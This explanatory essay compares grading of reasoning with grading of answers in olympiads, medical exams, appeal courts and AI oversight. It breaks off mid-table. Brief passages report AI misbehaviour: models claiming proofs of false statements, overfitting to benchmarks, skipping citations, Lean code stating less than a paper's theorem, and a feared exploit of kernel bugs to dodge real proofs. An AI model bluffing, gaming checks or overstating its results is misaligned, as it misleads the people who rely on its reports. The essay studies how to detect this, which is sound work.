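# Grading reasoning rather than answers: mathematics olympiads, medical boards, appeal courts and AI oversight

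## Why a right answer can hide bad reasoning

A correct answer does not prove that the reasoning behind it was correct. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both 6s gets 1/4, which is the right value, but the method is invalid. Crossing out both 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the true value is 1/2. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists the only four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators for which the trick works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

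A mistake is easy to miss when the answer is right. *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (Ekhad, 2017) retells a story from the game theorist Haim Shapira, who once stood in front of a class and "simplified" 64/16 to 4 by cancelling the 6s. A minute passed before one student objected. Ekhad is a name under which the mathematician Doron Zeilberger publishes his computer's work. The paper recommends the example to teachers whose students complain about getting zero for a lucky right answer.

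Those students want outcome grading, which scores only whether the final result is correct. Their teacher uses reasoning grading, which scores the steps, decisions or reasons given for the result. Reasoning grading usually needs a marking scheme, or rubric, which is a set of written rules for how many points each step or error is worth. Mathematics olympiads, medical examining boards and appeal courts have all had to make rules for cases where the result may be right but the reasoning is flawed. People who check the work of AI systems now face the same problem.

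### Four combinations

Sound and unsound reasoning can each lead to a right or a wrong result. In *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), an Amstat News column on judging decisions, the statistician Mark Otto names the four combinations. A good decision that turns out well is a deserved win, and one that turns out badly is a "bad beat", a term from poker. A bad decision that turns out badly gets its just deserts, and one that turns out well is dumb luck. Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because people learn from the good outcome to repeat the bad decision.

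How often good reasoning leads to a bad result depends on the subject. In mathematics, a valid argument from true premises cannot reach a false conclusion, so this happens almost only when a solver has the right method but makes an arithmetic mistake. In medicine it is common. The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the series of exams that leads to a US medical licence, includes simulated patients. The USMLE's *Step 3 Common Questions* warns candidates that such a patient may get worse despite ideal care, or improve with less than ideal care or none at all.

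Grading by outcome gives a lucky success the same mark as a deserved one. People tend to grade this way even when they think they shouldn't. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man, knowing that 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the man lived and −0.05 when they read that he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched pairs, students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the unsuccessful version higher 9% of the time. The group was small, but every student rated both versions, and many said they had repeated ratings they remembered, which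 if anything would have shrunk the effect.

Baron and Hershey accept that a judge who knows little about what the decision maker knew can reasonably treat a bad outcome as a sign of a bad decision, especially when the decision maker has a motive to deceive evaluators about what they knew. This is probably the best general argument for grading outcomes, and it also applies to AI systems, whose stated reasoning may not reflect what actually produced the answer.

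### How many right answers rest on unsound reasoning

Suppose 100 people attempt a problem and 60 of them reason soundly. Sound reasoning gets the right answer 95% of the time, and unsound reasoning gets it 30% of the time. Then 57 of the sound reasoners and 12 of the others answer correctly, so about 17% of the 69 correct answers come from unsound reasoning.

If the problem is harder, so that only 20 of the 100 reason soundly, and the other assumptions stay the same, the sound group produces 19 correct answers and the unsound group produces 24. More than half of the correct answers then come from unsound reasoning. If the problem is just as hard but the answer is difficult to guess, so that unsound reasoning succeeds only 2% of the time, the sound group still produces 19 correct answers and the unsound group produces fewer than two.

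| Solvers who reason soundly | Success rate of unsound reasoning | Right and sound, per 100 solvers | Right but unsound, per 100 solvers | Unsound share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 57 | 12 | 17% |
| 20% | 30% | 19 | 24 | 56% |
| 20% | 2% | 19 | 1.6 | 8% |

In general, if a fraction *s* of solvers reason soundly, and sound and unsound reasoning succeed with probabilities *p* and *u*, the ratio of unsound to sound among the right answers is

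(1 − *s*)/*s* × *u*/*p*.

The first factor grows as the problem gets harder and the second grows as the answer gets easier to guess. Going from the first row of the table to the second multiplies the first factor by six. Going from the second row to the third divides the second factor by fifteen. Reasoning grading therefore matters most where tasks are hard and answers are guessable. On an easy problem, or on a hard one with an unguessable answer, a correct answer is already decent evidence of sound reasoning. (The example holds *p* at 95% throughout, which is generous. If sound reasoners also slip more often on the hard problem and succeed only 70% of the time, the 56% becomes 63%.)

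The percentages are invented, but AI systems do have this problem. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found right answers with flawed reasoning across different models and sets of problems.

How easy an answer is to guess depends partly on the format of the question. Random guessing gets, on average, half of true/false questions right and a fifth of questions with five options. Multiple choice can also hide small calculation errors. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted* (2025) describes AI models that calculated a slightly wrong number and still chose the correct option because it was the closest one.

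The chance of reaching a right answer without sound reasoning also depends on what the solver has seen before. Answers in the AIME, a US mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different blind guesses would cover about 6% of the possibilities. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Mang, Chen and colleagues had a small AI model answer competition problems with no working, and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct one for between 33% and 73% of the problems, depending on the problem set, of which there were four. They suspect that the model had memorised some of the answers from its training data. The paper also lists unsound steps that can lead a model to a right answer, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4.

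### Three institutions that grade reasoning

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual competition for school students under 20. More than 110 countries each enter a team of up to six. Contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems to solve in four and a half hours without a calculator. They must write out complete proofs. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, each solution receives a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so a perfect total is 42. The host's markers and the leaders of the contestant's own team assess each script separately and then agree on a score. About half of the contestants win medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3.

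Doctors in the United States take one kind of exam for a licence to practise and another for certification in a specialty. State medical boards use results from the three-part USMLE when they decide whom to license. According to the USMLE's *Step 3 Exam Content*, the last part takes two days and has 412 multiple-choice questions and 13 or 14 computer simulations, in which the candidate orders tests and treatments, moves a simulated clock forward and sees how the patient responds. For specialty certification, the American Board of Emergency Medicine (ABEM) long used an oral exam as its final step, but replaced it with a new exam in March 2026. ABEM's *American Board of Emergency Medicine Launches Inaugural Certifying Exam* reports that more than 300 physicians travelled to Raleigh, North Carolina, to take the new exam in person. According to ABEM's *The Certifying Exam*, candidates talk through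 some cases with an examiner, and in others they deal with an actor playing a patient or carry out a procedure on equipment.

In a US federal criminal appeal, a panel of usually three judges reviews a finished trial by reading its record and the written arguments of both sides. The judges hear no witnesses, take no new evidence and have no jury, according to the U.S. Courts. The person appealing has to show that the trial court made a legal error and that the error affected the decision. A defendant may appeal a conviction, but the government may not appeal an acquittal, according to the U.S. Courts' guide for journalists. So appeal judges never see the trials in which a mistake led to a wrongful acquittal.

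These institutions grade for different purposes, so a rule that suits one may work badly for another. The olympiad ranks people, so it needs marks fine enough to separate one incomplete proof from another. Medical examiners protect patients, and a single dangerous act may matter more to them than a dozen good ones. An appeal court decides whether a judgment stands, which is close to a yes-or-no question, and overturning the judgment can mean the expense of another trial.

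Olympiads, medical boards and appeal courts also differ in what the grader knows. Olympiad markers have a solution in front of them, and medical boards choose the patient's illness when they write a simulated case. Appeal judges cannot look up whether the defendant committed the crime, and can only examine how the trial court reached its verdict.

### AI graders

An AI grader is a language model (a program that reads and writes text) that scores or judges work by a person or another model. The user supplies the work and instructions, often with a marking scheme, and the model returns a score or a verdict. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". The criteria can be broad. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) mentions correctness, relevance, coherence and whether the work followed its instructions.

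The main reason to use an AI grader is cost. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) calls human experts the gold standard for judging AI output, but prohibitively expensive and slow. Developers may want to grade millions of attempts while they train a model. A simple program can check some tasks in milliseconds for a fraction of a cent each, as *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) points out. For other tasks, developers have to pay people or run an AI grader. AI graders are most needed in process supervision, which trains a model on judgments of its individual reasoning steps and so requires many more judgments than grading final answers.

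Another reason is that human graders may not be able to assess the reasoning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that they might struggle with very long or complex AI output, particularly in fields where AI is beginning to outperform them. AI graders are usually tested by comparing their marks with those of human experts, but this test is unreliable if the experts cannot follow the work.

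It is not yet clear how far AI graders can be trusted. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* tested 37 models as graders and found the approach a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security checks. Finding the one bad step in a long proof is much harder. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) still treats human experts as the upper limit for quality and trust.

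### When the reasoning is the only evidence

Some results can be judged without grading the reasoning, because anyone with the right tools can check them directly. A sudoku, for example, takes far less time to check than to solve. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that preparation can make other tasks checkable too, as an answer key does for a competition problem and a thorough set of tests does for a computer program.

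A case from October 2026 shows what a direct check can and cannot settle. Widely used US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, a method of securing digital signatures, contain "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that the company's AI model had traced them to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing a separate version of the procedure to verify this. That check did not depend on how the model came up with the idea. But the procedure also yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as the standard's designers published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for why they left the others out. Until someone finds a way to test explanations of that choice, they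 can be judged only by their reasoning.

Many claims can't be checked against a known answer when they are first made. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a sentence to propose and years to test. Until the test is finished, people can judge only the argument for the diet. Proofs are also hard to check by their answers because, as Wang and colleagues note, they have no single final answer to compare with a key. A proof can be written in a formal language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, but someone must then make sure that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. In early 2025, Wang and colleagues still considered that translation a significant challenge.

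Even a perfect check of one result is weak evidence of how the solver will do on the next. This hardly matters for the seeds, because nobody needs to find them twice, but a licensing board cares about patients the candidate has not yet met. In the second row of the table, the people who got the hard problem right would solve only about 59% of similar problems afterwards if each kept reasoning the same way. Requiring a second right answer in a row cuts the share with unsound reasoning from 56% to 29%. A long examination graded on answers alone can therefore weed out much of the luck, as long as the luck is independent from one question to the next. It will not catch a candidate who has memorised the answers, or one whose faulty shortcut works on every question.

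## How often AI systems are right for bad reasons

To count the right answers that rest on bad reasoning, someone has to score the same work twice, once for the answer and once for the argument. Scoring the argument usually takes an expert. An easier method is to compare a model's score on a test that asks for answers with its score on one that asks for proofs, but this is less precise because the two tests contain different problems.

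### Answers and proofs in competitions

In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) rewrote olympiad-level inequality problems so that each had a checkable answer, such as the best possible constant in a bound, and gave them to 29 models. One AI grader checked the answer, and four others looked for particular faults in the working, such as generalising from a few numerical examples. When the working counted as well as the answer, accuracy on the same solutions fell by as much as 65.5 percentage points, and even OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, got less than 10%. A solution had to satisfy every grader, so a single false alarm was enough to fail it. False alarms may have made the drop look somewhat larger than it was, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

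*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's IMO-Bench, which takes the rougher approach. The benchmark has 400 problems with short answers and 60 that need full proofs. Experts adapted the short-answer problems from past contests so that models could not simply remember the solutions. Human experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7, as at the IMO. Half of the proof problems are basic, and the other half make up five complete olympiad papers.

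| Model | Answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22.3% | 11.9% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 71.8% | 83.8% | 37.6% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

The answer scores don't predict the proof scores well. Grok 4 got slightly more answers right than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think but only half as many marks on the advanced proofs. DeepSeek R1 scored about five points lower than GPT-5 on answers but got less than a fifth as many marks on the advanced proofs.

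Difficulty probably explains only a small part of the gap. About 29% of the answer problems are as hard as the two hardest problems on an IMO paper, and those two make up a third of the paper.

A proof score of 20% means that GPT-5 got full marks on at most 20% of the advanced problems. If it had the same success rates on a single set of problems, fewer than a third of its right answers would come with a complete proof. For Google's gold-medal system, the share could be as high as 82%, though Google DeepMind used the benchmark while developing that system, which may have inflated its score. But an incomplete proof isn't always a sign of bad reasoning, because someone can sensibly reach the right answer by working through small cases and spotting the pattern, without proving it.

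AI models' proofs were even worse earlier in 2025. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave leading models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of their release and had experts mark the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 25% of the marks, and every other model earned less than 5%. The failed solutions typically ended with a confident claim to have solved the problem.

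By July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 (heavy) could score 76.2% on the same six USAMO problems, but it scored 11.1% on 18 newly written problems in IMO-Bench. Luong and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a model becomes good at particular problems, or ones very like them, without gaining the general skill. Their own gold-medal system scored 69.0% on the USAMO and 61.1% on the new problems. So a proof, like an answer, can earn marks through familiarity, and proof scores are most informative when the model cannot have seen the problems.

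The 2026 USAMO provided six such problems. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper from ETH Zurich and Sofia University, GPT-5.5 scored 98% on them. A panel of AI graders marked the solutions, and people then reviewed all of them. The best models were also close to the maximum on the easier answer-only contests, so at this level there is hardly any gap left to measure between answer scores and proof scores.

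Scores at the IMO rose in the same way. The models that *MathArena* (2025) tested earned less than 40% on the 2025 proofs, although the best of them outperformed the top 1% of human participants over a range of competitions. Dawn (2025) reported that stronger systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. In 2026 the gold boundary was 29 points, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), and frontier models scored all 42. Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, tested how cheaply a model could win gold. In its *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, earned 30 points from graders who did not know which model had written the proofs. Cline ran the test only once and the score was one point above the boundary, so another run might have missed gold.

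### Research mathematics

Research problems are a harder test, partly because nobody has written a marking scheme for them. A grader can get round this by asking for a proof of a false statement. Any such proof must contain a mistake, so the grader knows the reasoning is bad without finding the bad step. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes 87 such problems, based on recent research papers, and reports that models frequently claimed to have proved the false statements. GPT-5.5, which scored 98% on the USAMO, got 74% on research-level questions with a checkable answer. In May 2026, therefore, a convincing proof from an AI system was much better evidence on an olympiad problem than on a research problem, where the statement to be proved might be false.

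A month later the First Proof test gave AI systems ten unseen research problems. The best system scored 6 out of 10, as Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. That system could consult several other companies' models when it got stuck. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* also reports that many solutions did not cite the work they drew on, a fault that checking their validity would not reveal. One organiser said people might call this plagiarism if a human did it.

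AI systems have since gone far beyond that level. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released proofs of hundreds of results, including the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to optimisation problems. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's Claude models, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. By November 25, OpenAI and Anthropic had both proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. OpenAI had also found that the exponent governing how fast a computer can multiply large matrices is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had never expected that kind of result to be much easier than P versus NP itself.

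Very few people are able to mark proofs like these, and they can't mark hundreds at once. Computers now do much of the checking.

### What a proof certificate settles

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In the formal language Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. If the kernel accepts a proof, every step is valid, so a true theorem cannot rest on a hidden mistake in the proof's code.

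The kernel could also have a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of kernel bugs in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding bugs. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one to avoid writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to. The usual protection is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

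AI results with Lean certificates have a very good record so far. By November 20, none had needed to be retracted, while several results without certificates had, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Three of the retractions were papers from OpenAI's October release of 722 papers, and all three had the same sign error. The release may have contained more bad papers, since people had read so few of the others closely.

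A certificate applies only to the statement written in the code, which may not be the statement people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. Buzzard's two lines of Lean look like this theorem, but the statement in them is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

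That slip would do little harm, because any attempt to prove a false statement would fail. A statement that is true but much easier to prove than intended is more dangerous. For example, if a condition in the code accidentally excluded every number, Lean would accept a very short proof because the statement would not apply to any numbers.

A more ordinary problem is that the code may cover only part of a paper. According to Xena, 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 of these (13%) the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, while its Lean code proves a corollary. Anyone who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the code covered more of the paper than it did.

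Just reading the statement is sometimes a big job. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to understand its statement take up about 5,600 lines of code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

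The Riemann hypothesis was much easier in this respect, although its proof runs to 17 million lines. Experts had already put the statement into Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and vetted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what volunteers did in the day after the release:

- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file.
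- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several checkers accepted the proof, including con-leche and another checker that also comes with a formal proof of its own soundness.

They ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof so that no malicious code in the original could interfere. The communities then said they were fully confident that the proof was correct.

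At that point nobody could explain why the proof worked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no paper for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, and that this will probably take years.

Even when there is a paper, its argument can be hard to follow. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has a Lean certificate, but the certificate covers only the code, which is separate from the paper. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked towards proving the conjecture for many years, read the paper on the night of its release. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes a text message in which Moshkovitz compared it to the writing of someone on psychedelics and complained that much of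 it was unclear. A marker who had only the paper might have given it a low score.

Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in 2009. It implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. A proof proposed in 2019 turned out to be fallacious. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a correct proof, which it had found with an unreleased Anthropic model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) had not yet understood the proof but gave two reasons for believing it: it had a machine-checkable Lean certificate, and human experts had gone over it and understood it.

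Four of these experts wrote an explanation for other researchers. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) divides the argument into four main steps and relates each to earlier work. They accepted a weaker numerical bound than the original's to make the key ideas clearer. Anthropic's public models helped them do this, so the kind of system that makes proofs hard to keep up with can also help people understand them.

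### Medical images

No program can certify a diagnosis as Lean certifies a proof, so experts have to read the reasoning. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (2024), Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. For each question, the model had to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge and reason step by step to a choice. Physicians then judged each part.

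GPT-4V chose the right option 81.6% of the time, against 77.8% for human physicians. But 35.5% of its right answers came with a flawed rationale. The most common flaw was misdescribing the image, which happened in 27.2% of the right answers.

These percentages work out to 169 right answers, about 60 of which had flawed rationales. If only right answers with sound rationales counted, GPT-4V's score would fall to about 53%. Comparing that with the physicians' 77.8% would be unfair, because nobody graded the physicians' reasoning and some of them presumably guessed too.

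GPT-4V is now a very old model, but *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) stress-tested six leading models, including GPT-5, on six sets of medical questions. The models often still chose the right answer with the image removed. They also changed their answers after trivial changes to the question, and gave convincing explanations with flawed reasoning.

If a model can answer a question without the image, a right answer is weak evidence that it can read the image. Its reasoning may still be sound, since the patient's history can be enough for a diagnosis. Gu and colleagues did not repeat the count of flawed rationales among right answers, so we can't tell from their results whether the 35.5% has gone up or down. Their results do show that the problem persisted for at least two years after GPT-4V, even as models' scores rose rapidly.

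### Code that passes its tests

Most benchmarks for AI programmers use outcome grading. The model changes a program to fix a reported problem, and the fix counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. Before accepting the change, the people who maintain the program would also want to know whether it breaks anything the tests don't cover and whether other programmers will be able to understand it.

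In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), the evaluation group METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the passing changes was fit to merge as it stood. Problems included missing tests for the new code, poor documentation and untidy code.

METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of this type. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and said whether they would accept each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR adjusted the AI results to allow for this variation in reviewers' judgments. After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the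 AI changes that passed the tests.

Some of these rejections are closer to matters of style than to bad reasoning, since a clumsy fix may still rest on a correct understanding of the problem. But maintainers also rejected changes for breaking other code or failing to do the main job, and in those cases the tests had passed work that was wrong. The AI models could not revise their code after a review, as a human programmer normally would, so the study is better evidence about the tests than about the limits of the models.

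The models in METR's study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current ones are much stronger. Over that period, the share of changes that passed the tests and the share that maintainers would accept both rose, but the second rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly. METR regards this trend as only suggestive. If it is real, the gap in code was growing while the gap in olympiad mathematics was closing.

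## How points are given for partial reasoning

Many olympiad scripts mix sound steps with gaps, and markers use a marking scheme to give each script a whole-number score from 0 to 7. The simplest method is additive scoring, which adds up the points for each part. Olympiads have traditionally avoided it because a script can contain many small correct steps and still be far from a solution. Some medical examiners have also moved away from giving a point for every correct step.

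### Solved or not solved

Evan Chen is an olympiad coach who runs the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), a contest that publishes its marking schemes. Chen (2025), in *Guidance for problem captains*, advises the people who write these schemes to separate solved problems from unsolved ones. An essentially solved problem earns 5 to 7 points and an unsolved one earns 0 to 2. Chen's *Contest Rules FAQs* explains what each score means at the USAMO:

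| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 7 | Solved |
| 6 | A tiny slip that the contestant could repair |
| 5 | A small gap or mistake that isn't central |
| 3 or 4 | Rare |
| 2 | A lot of genuine progress |
| 1 | Some significant progress |
| 0 | Special cases, busywork or just a lot of writing |

The marker's main decision is whether the script has all the main ideas. If it does, the marker starts from 7 and takes points off for mistakes; otherwise, the marker starts from 0 and adds points for progress. Markers use scores of 3 and 4 for two-part problems and for scripts that are hard to place in either group. In a geometry problem from the 2019 USEMO, for example, a solution that was complete except for the justification of one crucial step earned 4.

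The gap in the middle of the scale makes a contestant's total easy to interpret. Suppose someone essentially solves *k* of the six problems and no script gets a 3 or 4. The total is then between 5*k* and 7*k* + 2(6 − *k*), or 5*k* + 12. A contestant with 29 points, the gold boundary at the 2026 IMO, would therefore have solved four or five problems. If unsolved problems could earn up to 4 points each, a contestant could reach 29 with two full solutions and four near misses.

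Chen thinks a marking scheme should determine the score of most normal scripts. The problem captain, who is in charge of marking a given problem, personally decides the scores of unusual ones so that they are treated consistently.

### What the answer is worth

One problem from the 2021 USEMO asks for every positive whole number *n* such that 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly *n* divisors. The number 6 works, because 2⁶ − 1 is 63, which has the six divisors 1, 3, 7, 9, 21 and 63. The full list is 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 and 32. A patient contestant can find most of these by trial and error and guess the rest from the pattern, but the hard part is proving that there are no others.

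A contestant who writes down only the correct list gets 0. One who gives a sound proof but ends up with a wrong list gets 6 of the 7 points, or all 7 if the only mistake was leaving out the number 1. Outcome grading would give full marks for the correct list alone and none for the sound proof with a wrong list.

Markers used the same values for a 2019 problem about functions that turn polynomials into polynomials. They gave 0 points for the correct answer alone and deducted 1 point for a wrong answer in an otherwise complete solution.

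### When 2 + 2 = 7

Olympiad markers use the shorthand "2 + 2 = 7" for a common way of scoring two-part problems. Either half alone earns 2 points, and both together earn 7.

An additive scheme would give 3 points for each half of a problem and 1 for putting them together. A contestant who solves half of each of three problems would then get 9 points and beat someone who solves one problem completely and gets 7. Under 2 + 2 = 7, where each half alone earns 2 points and a full solution earns 7, the three halves earn only 6, so the full solution wins.

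This protection is limited, because four half-solved problems earn 8 points, which again beats one full solution. Some problems Chen has seen use 1 + 1 = 7 instead. If every problem were marked that way, six half-solved problems would earn only 6 points, less than one full solution. Chen has also seen a more generous split, 3 + 5 = 7.

Chen wants contest results to depend as little as possible on the marking schemes. In one example in the guidance, Alice and Bob each solve two problems, but Bob also gets 5 points for an unfinished attempt at a problem Alice solved, because the captain for that problem was lenient. Bob wins by 19 points to 14. Chen has seen similar cases many times.

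Points for partial results are not always added together. The 2019 polynomial problem had three partial results worth 1 point each and one worth 2. A contestant who proved all four got 2 points, the value of the largest. Adding the points would have given 5, the score for an essentially complete solution with a small gap, even though the contestant had no such solution.

Some schemes treat deductions in the same way. For example, a complete solution might have a mistake that carries a 2-point deduction and a wrong final answer that carries a 1-point deduction. If the deductions are added together, as they were for the polynomial problem, the solution gets 4 points, which is below the solved range. If only the largest deduction applies, as it did for the divisor problem, the solution gets 5 and stays within the range.

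A contestant can also lose more points for omitting a step than they would earn for that step alone. A proof by induction shows that a statement holds for the first number, and then that if it holds for one number it must hold for the next. Checking the first number is often trivial. A contestant who forgets this check in an otherwise complete proof might lose a point, but one who did only the check would probably get nothing.

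When a problem can be solved in several ways, each approach gets its own list of items, and points from different approaches are never added together. In the divisor problem, proving that a certain factor must be a perfect square earned 2 points under one approach, and proving that *n* must be 6 or a power of a prime earned 3 points under another. A contestant who did both but got no further would score 3 rather than 5, because these are steps in two separate, unfinished proofs.

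Addition still suits some problems. Chen advises captains to use whatever arithmetic fits the problem, as long as they state it. A hard geometry problem from 2020 used an unusual mixture of rules for its four items, which were worth 1, 1, 2 and 0 points. The points added up as usual, so a contestant with the first three items got 4. If the contestant also had the last item, a remark that earned nothing by itself, the proof was complete and the score rose to 7.

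### Naming a theorem and using it

The USEMO tries not to give points for what Chen calls name-dropping. If part of a solution applies a theorem to some object, the scheme should give a point for applying it and drawing the right conclusion. If mentioning the theorem were enough, contestants could earn points by listing buzzwords.

For example, one solution to the divisor problem uses Zsigmondy's theorem, which guarantees new prime factors as the powers of 2 get larger. A contestant who only stated the resulting lower bound on the number of prime factors got 0 points. Contestants earned their first points by using that bound to show that the number of divisors had to be as small as the theorem allowed.

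Many geometry problems can in principle be solved by giving every point coordinates and working through the algebra. At the USEMO, an attempt of this kind that stops halfway usually earns points only for any geometric facts it has established. Setting up the equations shows that the contestant knows a general method, but nearly everyone at that level knows it, and the setup is little evidence that the method would have worked.

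### The case for generosity

Contests differ in how much they give for incomplete work. Chen attributes this partly to national culture, and describes the United States as traditionally one of the strictest countries. The IMO is more generous, and has been getting more so. *Against exploitable rubrics* (vEnhance, 2024), a post on Chen's blog, reports that more and more IMO schemes divide the 7 points into chunks and add up the ones a contestant earns. On one 2018 problem about a sequence of numbers, contestants could get a point just for proving that none of the numbers was zero.

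The usual argument for more generous partial credit is that low scores discourage students who solve few problems. Another is that a contest needs to rank its weaker contestants as well as its stronger ones, and if most of the weaker ones solve nothing, scores of 0, 1 or 2 on each problem do little to separate them.

Chen accepts some extra generosity on the first problem of each day, which is meant to be the easiest, but would prefer to give students more problems they can solve. Each paper could have four problems instead of three, two of them easy. This would deal with the discouragement without giving more points for unfinished work, but it would mean a longer exam or less time per problem. Chen also objects that generous schemes encourage students to hunt for points instead of solutions.

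Small scores still matter under the strict approach. At the 2026 IMO, a contestant with four perfect solutions and no other points would have scored 28, one short of gold. Whether work on a fifth problem earned the missing point could depend on how much credit its marking scheme gave for a first observation.

### Four decisions in an emergency

In 1992 the Medical Council of Canada introduced a different kind of partial scoring in its qualifying exam. Candidates worked through clinical cases and earned points only for the key features, which are the steps that are essential to resolving a case or where candidates most often go wrong.

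The Council's *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* (2012) includes the case of a 24-year-old woman who is 31 weeks pregnant. She comes to the emergency department after two hours of bright red vaginal bleeding, without any pain. The candidate writes down one leading diagnosis and then chooses immediate steps from a list of 16, selecting "as many as are appropriate". Four decisions count:

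- diagnosing placenta praevia, in which the placenta lies low in the womb, over or near its opening;
- not doing a pelvic examination, because it may cause fatal bleeding;
- not sending the patient home;
- ordering a pelvic ultrasound scan to find out where the placenta is.

Each decision scores 0 or 1, and the score for the case is their average. A candidate who names more than one diagnosis gets 0 for the diagnosis. One who selects more than six steps gets 0 for the other three decisions. Candidates know that they may lose points for choosing too much, but not where the limit is.

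| Candidate's response | Diagnosis | No pelvic examination | Not sent home | Scan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
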